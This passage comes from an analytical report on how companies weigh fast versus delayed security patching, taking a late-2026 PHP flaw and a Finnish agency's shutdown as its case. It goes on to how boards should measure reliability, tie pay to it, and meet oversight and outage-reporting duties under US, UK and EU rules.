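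| 21 October, 09:45 | A Finnish government agency starts closing public access to its services |
| 10:13 | CrowdSec's temporary filter is running |
| 10:37 | The filter blocks an attempt on a customer's server |
| 13:34 | The flaws appear in the public register |
| 14:00 | PHP releases its fix |
| 26 October | CISA confirms exploitation and gives federal agencies until the 29th |

Valtori, the Finnish agency that runs computer systems for the government, closed services more than four hours before a fix was available. Demokraatti's *Valtori* (2026) reports that nobody had broken in and that the agency closed the services to protect them. The National Land Survey's website was among the first to go offline. Dutch authorities and the European Patent Office also restricted services that day.

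Bringing systems back online took much longer than waiting for the fix. The next morning Valtori warned that restoring everything could take weeks, partly because staff had to test the updated systems carefully, according to Demokraatti's *Valtorilta ikävä ilmoitus* (2026). A day later the agency said it had repaired the significant systems that affect citizens, Lapin Kansa's *Valtori* (2026) reported. A company that plans to go offline should therefore allow for days of downtime, even if it expects a patch the same afternoon.

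The widely feared wave of break-ins had not happened by late October. CrowdSec saw 1,187 internet addresses try to exploit the flaws in five days but found no mass exploitation, because no public attack code worked reliably on a standard PHP installation. However, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded takeovers of decoy servers. Palo Alto Networks had suggested that attackers used the flaws against a European government agency, but withdrew the suggestion because it could not confirm how they got in.

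In hindsight, many of the Finnish sites might have been safe if Valtori had left them open. But closing them wasn't a mistake, because Valtori couldn't know on the Wednesday morning how well the attacks would work. Going offline makes sense if a day's closure costs less than the daily chance of a successful attack multiplied by the cost of that attack. If an attack would cost $5 million and closing a website costs $20,000 a day (both invented figures), closure is worthwhile once the chance exceeds 0.4 per cent a day. Closure is justified at a much lower chance of attack for a land registry that people can consult next week than for a shop that takes all its orders online.

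### When waiting pays

Once a patch exists, the same reasoning gives a rule for delaying it. Waiting *d* days pays if

(fall in the chance of breakage) × (cost of breakage) > *d* × (daily chance of attack) × (cost of an attack).

The attack in question is a successful one on this particular company through this particular flaw.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. A patch has a 2 per cent chance of breaking something if a company installs it today, and a 0.5 per cent chance if the company waits seven days and learns from others. A breakage costs $500,000 and an attack costs $5 million. Waiting reduces the expected cost of breakage by 0.015 × $500,000 = $7,500. The break-even chance of attack is therefore

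$7,500 ÷ (7 × $5 million) ≈ 0.021 per cent a day,

or about one in 4,700. If the daily chance is lower, the company should wait, and if it is higher, the company should patch now.

| Flaw | Daily chance of attack | Expected attack cost over seven days | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On an internal machine, no known exploitation | 0.001% | $350 | Wait |
| At break-even | 0.021% | $7,500 | Either |
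| On a public server, attackers already using it | 0.5% | $175,000 | Patch now |

The company could also install the fix after a day or two, which may be the best wait for many patches. Suppose the chance of breakage falls from 2 to 1 per cent on the first day, as the earliest users report problems, and takes six more days to reach 0.5 per cent. Waiting the first day saves $5,000 and is worthwhile if the daily chance of attack is no more than 0.1 per cent. Waiting the other six days saves only $2,500 in total, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 0.008 per cent.

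Better testing would also shorten the wait, as Collins's complaint suggests. If automated tests could achieve the whole fall to 0.5 per cent in one day, the break-even chance would be seven times higher, at 0.15 per cent.

The least well-supported number in the calculation is the chance that a patch breaks something. Steinhauer says that large numbers of fixes "can break things", and former White House official Anne Neuberger told Reuters that "some can cause problems" (in the report that The Straits Times carried), but neither gives a rate. DORA's model uses failure rates of 5 and 6 per cent, but those are for changes that companies make to their own software, not patches from suppliers.

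A company can better estimate how often updates fail from its own records, by counting the updates it installed last year and how many it had to undo or repair. If four out of 200 went wrong, the rate is 2 per cent, although with so few failures the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per cent. Even a rough estimate is useful, because the daily chance of attack varies from one flaw to another by far more than this range.

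### Putting exploited flaws first

Known exploitation is a good clue to the chance of attack, which nobody can measure directly. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers told Reuters that attackers were known to have used 1,363 of the year's 100,000 published flaws, or about 1.4 per cent. By early November 2026, CISA had added 217 flaws that year to its narrower official list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue.

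News that attackers are using a flaw can change the decision. Suppose they break into one in 50 unpatched companies within a week. That is about 0.29 per cent a day, 13 times the break-even chance in the example. For a flaw with no news of exploitation, the company might multiply that daily rate by 1.4 per cent, which gives about 0.004 per cent a day, a fifth of break-even. The company should install the patch for the exploited flaw today and can wait to install the other.

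Large updates complicate this because the chances for each flaw add up. An update that repairs six flaws of the second kind already passes break-even, and Microsoft's updates repair hundreds. This is a better argument against waiting than Goldstein's, but it holds only if each extra flaw is as dangerous as the average one, and the recount Lichtenberg cites suggests that many are less dangerous.

Severity ratings are a poor substitute for evidence of attacks. In November Microsoft knew of attacks on only one of its flaws, an Outlook bug that could leak a scrambled form of a user's password. Microsoft rated it "moderate", and by Security NEXT's count the other 1,092 flaws all had higher ratings, 63 of them "critical". A team that fixed the flaws in order of severity would have left the one known to be under attack until last.

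The Outlook fix also came in an Office update. A company could have sent that update to everyone at once, as Jack Bicer of the patching company Action1 advised, while rolling out the Windows update more slowly.

Some exploited flaws are more urgent than others. CISA gave federal agencies nearly three weeks, until the end of November, to fix the Outlook bug, but only three days to fix the PHP one. The Outlook attack works only if someone opens a malicious file, while the PHP attack needs no help from anyone inside the organization.

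The official list also necessarily lags behind attacks. *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026) reports that, as of 21 October, CISA had not yet seen any exploitation of the PHP flaws. The first attempts had come four days earlier, and CISA added the flaws to the list on the 26th. A company that waited for the listing would have left its servers open for five days after the fix came out. A flaw that can be exploited without a password on an internet-facing machine therefore deserves quick treatment, before anyone confirms an attack.

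Chris Goettl of Ivanti, which sells patching software, told Krebs that 44 per cent of the year's exploited flaws were in devices at the edge of a network or in tools for managing computers remotely. He would treat the few flaws under attack as urgent and leave the rest on the normal schedule. Goldstein is right about the urgent flaws, which included the PHP one, but he generalises from one of the year's most dangerous flaws to all patches.

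### Making a fast patch less dangerous

A company can also change the numbers in the rule by rolling out patches in stages, which reduces the damage from a bad one. With 1,000 laptops, it might update 10 on Tuesday, 100 on Wednesday and the rest on Friday, stopping if any develop problems. If the patch breaks one laptop in ten, there is a 65 per cent chance that the fault will appear in the first group, and it is almost certain to appear in the second. If the patch breaks one in 100, those chances fall to about 10 and 63 per cent.

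The machines that get a fix first have to resemble the rest. Trying it on ten new laptops in the IT department won't reveal a clash with the accounts team's old printer software, just as Microsoft's load tests on weaker servers didn't reveal its July bug. Some faults appear only when every machine is busy. A company with a single central payments system can't try a fix on a few machines first, so it needs a realistic test copy of that system.

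When a company installs a security fix in stages, the machines scheduled last stay open to attack for longer. For an urgent flaw, the company can shorten the stages from days to hours and begin with an exposed machine it can spare, such as one of four web servers that share the same work.

A company that can quickly return to the previous version (a rollback) should patch sooner, because a breakage costs it less. In the example, if a tested rollback cuts the cost of a breakage from $500,000 to $50,000, waiting a week saves only $750 and the break-even chance drops to about 0.002 per cent a day.

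Rolling back a patch reopens the flaw, so the company still needs protection until a better patch arrives. An update that converts a database to a new format may be impossible to undo without a copy of the old data, which is one reason Krebs advises readers to back up before they install anything. After three months, other changes may also depend on the new version, which would make rollback harder.

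While a company tests a patch, it can lower the risk of attack by putting a filter in front of its web server to block requests that look like attempts to use the known flaw. CrowdSec had such a filter running 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP released its fix. If the daily chance of attack is 0.1 per cent and the filter stops nine attempts in ten, the expected cost of waiting a week falls from $35,000 to $3,500, which makes a week's testing worthwhile.

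CrowdSec sells the filter, and its count of blocked requests can't show how many attacks a filter would miss. An attacker may disguise a request to get past the filter, and a filter that is too strict will block customers. Filtering can help protect a system until a scheduled test of the patch, but if no date is set for installing the patch, the filter can easily become an excuse for never doing so.

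### Whether the flood will pass

Steinhauer expects the number of newly found flaws to follow a bell curve, eventually falling as companies repair the underlying problems. Old software contains a finite number of flaws, and fewer remain as AI finds them and engineers repair them. On this view, the present rush is a one-off effort to clear decades of neglected mistakes.

Microsoft's monthly totals of security flaws don't yet show a peak. Infosecurity Magazine's headlines give 570 flaws in July, 400 in August, 974 in September, more than 1,400 in October and 1,235 in November. The November fall could be the start of a decline, but the total rose steeply after the August fall. New AI models may also find flaws that earlier ones missed, and companies are adding new code faster.

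Steinhauer and Perlroth could both be right, since a peak next year would still leave many months of instability. A company can act without knowing which of them is right. It can hire contractors for the backlog, as Bank of America did, and spend its permanent budget on automated tests and rollback, which will be useful at any volume of patches.

### What the board decides and what engineers decide

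A board can't judge 1,093 flaws, and it shouldn't order engineers to install every patch within 48 hours. That deadline would force them to rush hundreds of patches that could safely wait, and would take testers away from the few urgent ones.

The board's job is to decide how much harm the company will accept. Engineers can estimate how long a bad patch might stop payroll, but they have no special authority to decide whether a day without payroll is worse than a small chance of having every employee's bank details stolen. The board can settle such trade-offs in advance, set a deadline for fixing flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and pay for the staff and test systems needed to meet it.

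Engineers then decide which patches are urgent, which machines get them first, how long each stage lasts and when to roll back. If they want to delay a patch past the deadline because it breaks an important system, the executive responsible for that system should accept the risk in writing, with a review date.

The board also has to decide beforehand who may close a service and who may reopen it. On 21 October, PHP released its fix four and a quarter hours after Valtori began to close its services. If a company had needed a board meeting to take its website down, the fix would probably have come out before the board decided.

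## What boards can measure and what they answer for

Once a board has decided how much harm it will accept, it needs to know whether the company stays within that limit. The usual reliability figures can look good even in a month when a service fails the people who depend on it. Directors also need to know what the law expects of them, since some of the rules written for break-ins don't clearly cover accidents.

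### What directors were hearing in November

A week after the Microsoft outage began, KPMG's US chief executive, Tim Walsh, said executives discussing AI now talked mainly about business transformation and cyber risk, while fears about jobs were fading. He cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's cybersecurity programmes (Revell, 2026, *Boardroom AI talks turn from job cuts to cyber threats*).

This shift probably began before the outages. In October, Lichtenberg (2026), in *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K*, reported that 85 per cent of the 400 chief executives of large US companies surveyed by KPMG expected cybercrime and cyber insecurity to affect their organisation's prosperity over the next three years. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) of about 600 directors of US public companies, 69 per cent put cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property among their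 main worries about AI, and 44 per cent named heavy investment without clear returns. A week before the outages, Jaeger (2026), in *BDO 2026 Board Survey*, reported that boards expected keeping pace with AI and other new technology to be their biggest challenge.

A board that thinks mainly about attackers could miss failures like November's. Intelligence director Jay Clayton linked those failures to "maintenance and technical changes" when he spoke to a House committee, according to *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing* (Gooding, 2026). If a board's only technology report comes from the head of security, it may hear a lot about intruders but very little about maintenance.

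Guidance for directors mostly advises them to learn enough to question management. The National Association of Corporate Directors' handbook on cyber risk advises boards to secure access to expertise, discuss the subject regularly at meetings and have management estimate the financial exposure. Gloede (2026) writes in *Boards are sleepwalking into the AI era* that directors should be able to "question assumptions, understand dependencies, and see where risk is accumulating", but needn't become software engineers.

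Many of these advisers also sell help with the problem. Walsh told Fortune in October that the cyber risk in decades-old infrastructure was "a multi-billion dollar business opportunity" for KPMG. Deloitte, which offers directors guidance in *AI Governance*, sells cyber consulting and lists Workday among its alliance partners. A board can start with the advice that costs almost nothing to follow, such as asking to see the record of the last recovery test.

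### Five measures and how they mislead

Uptime is the share of a period when a service was available. A service with 99.9 per cent uptime is down for about 8.8 hours a year. Microsoft's outage would by itself reduce uptime to 99.7 per cent for the year or 96.7 per cent for November, so a supplier can report a higher figure by choosing a longer period.

Someone also has to decide what counts as available. The Nevada System of Higher Education's *Resolved* (2026) reports that on 24 August 2026 Workday told customers on WD1, a group of its systems, that they could reach their tenants again, although search was still failing intermittently. An employee who couldn't find a record might have called that an outage. Supplier contracts often exclude scheduled maintenance from downtime, so a customer should check how its contract treats emergency maintenance, such as Workday's on WD1 in November.

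The change failure rate is the share of changes that cause a failure and need repair or reversal. A team with five failures in 100 changes has a rate of 5 per cent. If it makes 1,000 changes and 20 fail, its rate drops to 2 per cent, but users have four times as many failures. The rate also counts a misspelt label the same as a stopped payroll. Microsoft's defective July update would have counted as a success until November.

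The recovery time objective is only a plan, so a board should compare it with the time achieved in a test. Even the test result may be too optimistic if staff knew the date, restored only a small part of the data or stopped timing when the server restarted. After the main impact ended, Microsoft still needed about twelve hours to clear the email backlog. Averages can also hide the longest outage. If nine outages last ten minutes each and a tenth lasts 24 hours, the median is ten minutes and the mean is about two and a half hours.

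An impact tolerance is the longest disruption of a service that an organisation or its regulator will accept. It is the most useful of the five for a board because it describes harm to the people who use the service. But a company that sets its own tolerance can make it so long that no disruption ever exceeds it, and a limit in hours doesn't show how many people a disruption affects.

The last measure is the number of critical security fixes the company has failed to install by its own deadline. The count depends on which flaws are rated "critical", and Microsoft gave only a "moderate" rating to the one November flaw it knew attackers were using. A manager can get the count to zero by extending deadlines or rushing out fixes without testing them.

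An official can also call an event a success by choosing a favorable measure. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told the House committee that more than 4,000 planes had landed without a single incident after the ground stop began, which he called "a great success". It was a success for safety, but that measure leaves out the passengers whose flights never left. An airline's board would need figures for both safety and the flights that never left.

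### A payroll report on one page

The invented company with 400 employees has a bank that needs the payment file by noon on the Wednesday before payday. Its payroll service was down only once in the year, from 8 a.m. to 4:30 p.m. on Wednesday 25 November. That is 8.5 hours out of 8,760, so the supplier reports 99.9 per cent uptime and that it met its target.

The clerk sent the file that afternoon, after the deadline. Thursday was Thanksgiving, so the bank paid everyone on Monday instead of Friday. A more useful report to the board would look like this:

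| Item | Year to 30 November |
|---|---|
| Uptime | 99.9%; target met |
| Payrolls on time | 11 of 12 |
| Worst result | 400 people waited three extra days for their pay |
| Impact tolerance | 24 hours' delay; breached |
| Recovery time | Objective 4 hours; 3 hours in May's test; 8.5 hours on 25 November |
| Changes that caused a failure | 1 of 50; an update the evening before the deadline |
| Overdue critical fixes | None, after two extended deadlines |
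| Fallback | October's payment file, saved but never tested with the bank |
| Decision for the board | Whether to pay for a yearly test of the fallback and keep routine updates away from payroll deadlines |

The second row is more informative for directors than the first. The wording of the tolerance also matters. If the board had set it at "one working day", the company would have stayed within it, even though employees went without their pay over a holiday weekend.

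The May test explains part of the gap in recovery times. Engineers restored a quarter of the records on a quiet morning, and the board saw only that they had beaten the objective by an hour. A director who had asked how much data the engineers had restored would have learned that nobody had tested a full recovery.

The company was unlucky, though perhaps less so than it seems. If the clerk can send the file only between 10 a.m. and noon on the day it is due, one 8.5-hour outage a year, starting at a random time, would block that whole window about once in 110 years. But failures don't happen at random. Payroll systems are busiest just before a deadline, and a fault that occurs only under heavy load, like Microsoft's, is most likely then.

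A supplier can't calculate the second row for its customers because they pay people on different days. *Software company with thousands of Fortune 500 clients joins Microsoft* (McGreevy, 2026) reports that Workday's outage affected Walmart, Target and Netflix. Each of them would have to count its own missed deadlines.

### When pay depends on the figures

Goldstein suggested judging technology leaders partly on uptime, but tying a bonus to uptime can discourage necessary work. Suppose a manager will receive $50,000 if uptime reaches 99.9 per cent for the year, and the service has already been down for eight hours by the end of October. An upgrade that needs two more hours of downtime would save the company an expected $60,000 a year by making a serious stoppage less likely, but the manager would lose the bonus. If the manager waits until January to do the upgrade, the bonus is safe and the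 company bears about $10,000 in expected losses.

If the service fails for ten hours in March, the manager loses the bonus, which then provides no incentive to prevent further outages that year.

A manager can also protect a bonus by describing a failure as "slow performance" or by discouraging staff from recording it. The board then loses a possible early warning of something worse. A director can check for this by comparing the incident log with calls to the help desk. If 300 people called about payroll on a day with no recorded incident, the director should ask why none was recorded.

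Google's reliability engineers use an "error budget", which treats permitted downtime as an allowance that a team can use to make changes. This makes it easier to justify a planned two-hour upgrade. But when little of the budget is left, a manager whose bonus depends on staying within it will be just as reluctant to approve the upgrade as they would be without an error budget.

Microsoft tied part of its senior leaders' pay to progress on security in 2024, after the federal review of the government email theft. Security targets might not have rewarded anyone for load-testing the July update on newer machines. A board that wants to tie pay to reliability could reward work that managers control, such as completing realistic recovery tests and fixing the problems found. It could also reduce pay for concealing an incident, but never for reporting one.

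### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have the most developed law on directors' oversight. Microsoft is a Washington corporation and Apple a Californian one, so Delaware law doesn't govern their boards. Under the standard from the 1996 *Caremark* case, shareholders can hold directors liable if they made no effort to set up a system for reporting on important risks, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. In both cases, shareholders have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing carelessness.

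In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders of the ice cream maker Blue Bell alleged that its board had no committee, regular process or schedule for overseeing food safety. The company's contaminated products had killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. A payroll company's directors would find it hard to argue that keeping payroll running is any less central to their business.

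Courts have so far been more forgiving about technology. In 2022 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach its customers. The shareholders complained that the board had gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. The judge accepted that the oversight might have been poor, but found that the shareholders had not adequately alleged bad faith, partly because the board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees. He also doubted that directors could be liable for failing to monitor a business risk when the company had broken no law. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal the next year.

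An accidental outage would usually make an even weaker case, since it often involves no breach of law and no sign that directors ignored a warning. A board that receives something like the payroll page every quarter, and asks about the missed deadline, faces little risk under *Caremark*. The risk is greater for a board that never asked for any report on the service its company depends on. The Court of Chancery decided in a 2023 case about McDonald's that executives also owe a duty of oversight, so a technology chief who hides repeated failures could face a claim too.

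Minutes have mattered more since 2025, when Delaware narrowed the records that shareholders can usually demand, largely to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. If a director asks about recovery tests and the minutes don't record it, the board may struggle to prove that the director asked.

### Reporting an outage that had no intruder

Some reporting rules clearly cover accidents, while the main US disclosure rule is uncertain.

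| Rule | Does it cover an accidental outage? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US securities rule on cybersecurity incidents | Possibly, if it is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material |
| US bank notification rule | Yes, if it seriously disrupts banking | 36 hours after the bank decides that it qualifies |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Yes, if it is "major" | Four hours after the firm classifies it as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it |

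The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2023 securities rule defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" that endangers a company's systems or data. When it adopted the rule, the SEC said that an accident is generally unauthorised, even without malicious activity. That reading fits Workday's case quite well, because nobody authorised the recovery system to reach live data. It fits Microsoft's less well, because engineers had approved the July update and were wrong only about its effects. The definition also covers systems that a company uses but doesn't own, so a Workday customer might have had something to disclose.

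In practice, most cases depend on whether the outage was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A day of failed log-ins would rarely qualify at a bank the size of JPMorgan Chase. CrowdStrike described its faulty 2024 update to investors in a filing under the heading for voluntary announcements, not the one for cybersecurity incidents. A company that makes no special announcement must still avoid misleading investors. Federal appeals courts have allowed suits against companies that warned something "could" happen when it already had.

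The bank rule, in force since 2022, is clearer. When regulators adopted it, their examples of reportable incidents included a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages for customers and employees. Chase's failure on 16 November seems likely to qualify. Regulators treat these notices as confidential, so Chase may have sent one even though none is public. Firms that provide certain services to banks must also warn their bank customers as soon as possible about a serious disruption that has lasted, or is likely to last, four hours or more.

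There have been efforts to change several of these rules. Banking associations asked the SEC in May 2025 to withdraw its incident rule, and the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports in November 2025. Companies should have their lawyers confirm the current text before they put a deadline into an outage plan.

### Impact tolerance in UK and EU regulation

UK financial regulators legally require banks, insurers and many payment firms to identify the services whose failure would seriously harm customers or markets, and to set an impact tolerance, or maximum tolerable disruption, for each. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within those limits in "severe but plausible" circumstances, whether the disruption comes from a bad update, an attack or any other cause. The board must approve the firm's written self-assessment.

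This approach requires a firm to start with what its customers need. A bank might decide, for example, that customers must be able to make urgent payments again within 12 hours. It then has to find out whether its people, buildings, software and suppliers could meet that limit if the main system failed. Because the firm sets its own limit, supervisors have to challenge one that is too lenient.

Regulators can penalize companies and their executives for outages that no attacker caused. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022, under rules that predate impact tolerances. The next year they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank properly supervised a supplier.

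The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to Google's research programme with the same abbreviation) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk and requires its members to keep their knowledge up to date through regular training. In November 2025, EU supervisors placed 19 suppliers, including Microsoft's Irish subsidiary, under direct oversight because financial firms depend on them heavily.

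Most employers that use Workday or Microsoft 365 aren't subject to these financial rules, but they can still use the method. The payroll company's 24-hour limit, for example, is an impact tolerance even if no regulator reviews it.

### What has followed the outages

Three weeks is too short for courts to have decided who was liable for the November failures. Much of the official response so far has come from Congress, including the hearing at which Clayton and Mullin spoke. House leaders called CrowdStrike's chief executive to testify after a faulty update disabled about 8.5 million machines in 2024 (Cheddar, *Congress calls CrowdStrike CEO to testify over worldwide tech crash*). After a Verizon outage in January 2026, the chairman of the same House committee requested a briefing from the company, and Verizon gave affected customers $20 credits (Roy, 2026, *Verizon, FCC Requested To Brief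 House Panel on Outages*).

Credits like these are usually much smaller than a business customer's loss. If a supplier refunds one day of a $60,000 annual subscription, the customer gets $164. The lift inspection firm in the earlier example would lose $5,000 on the same day.

A customer that wants more may have to sue, and the 2024 CrowdStrike failure suggests that suing is slow. Delta Air Lines claimed losses of more than $500 million, and in 2025 a Georgia judge allowed most of its case to continue. In January 2026 a federal judge in Texas dismissed a suit by CrowdStrike's shareholders because they had not adequately alleged an intent to deceive.

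It is hard to judge how investors reacted to Workday's outage. Its shares fell more than 7 per cent in late trading on 24 November, but *Workday shares fall as soft subscription forecast overshadows third-quarter beat* (Riley, 2026) attributes the fall to a weak forecast of subscription revenue for the current quarter. The results covered the three months to 31 October, before the outage. Workday also raised its full-year subscription forecast slightly, to $9.958 billion, which suggests that it expected the outage to cost it little this year. Any customers who decide to leave will probably do so when their contracts end, so the lost revenue would appear later.

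Workday's chief executive, Aneel Bhusri, told investors that AI products had brought in nearly $150 million of new annual contract value during the quarter, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Investors can compare that number from quarter to quarter. A count of missed payroll deadlines would be at least as useful to the company's customers.

### Board targets or tests of management's evidence

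Supporters of board-level targets can argue that managers take seriously the targets that directors track. A limit on late pay also gives the board a reason to fund the fallback before anyone needs it.

The objection is that many boards lack the knowledge to choose good technical targets. In PwC's survey, 71 per cent of directors said their board needed stronger AI skills to oversee the company effectively. Yet only 27 per cent considered specialised expertise, in areas such as AI or cybersecurity, very important when choosing a new director, compared with 81 per cent for fit with the board's culture. Such a board could easily demand 99.99 per cent uptime, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year, without knowing what it would cost or whether users would notice.

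Giving boards more figures won't necessarily help them. A speaker in KPMG's *Top 10 questions about CISO's boardroom strategy* (2026) recalls security chiefs of ten years ago giving boards so much data and jargon that directors' eyes were "probably glazing over", and recommends conversations about trust and the brand instead. Such conversations are easier to follow but harder to check. Directors can understand "11 of 12 payrolls were on time" without technical training, and they can verify it.

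This suggests that boards should set targets only for harm to customers and employees, and leave engineers to choose the technical ones. Directors can then test management's evidence with a few questions:

| Question | Evidence to request | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| How long can our most important services be missing, and who gets hurt first? | A limit for each service, in hours and people | The same limit for everything |
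| When did we last recover one of them completely? | The test record, with start and finish times and the amount of data | Only the planned time |
| Could we undo a change made three months ago? | A demonstration on a test copy | "We have rollback" |
| Which overdue fixes are on machines that outsiders can reach? | A list with owners and dates | A single total |
| Which failures did users notice before we did? | Help desk calls beside the incident log | No such failures all year |

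Neely's question about trading for 48 hours without two vendors would fit the same list. A director can notice that a test record is missing or three years old without judging the engineering. If nobody on the board can interpret the record, the directors can ask internal audit or an outside engineer, preferably one who won't be selling the company the repair, to repeat one test.
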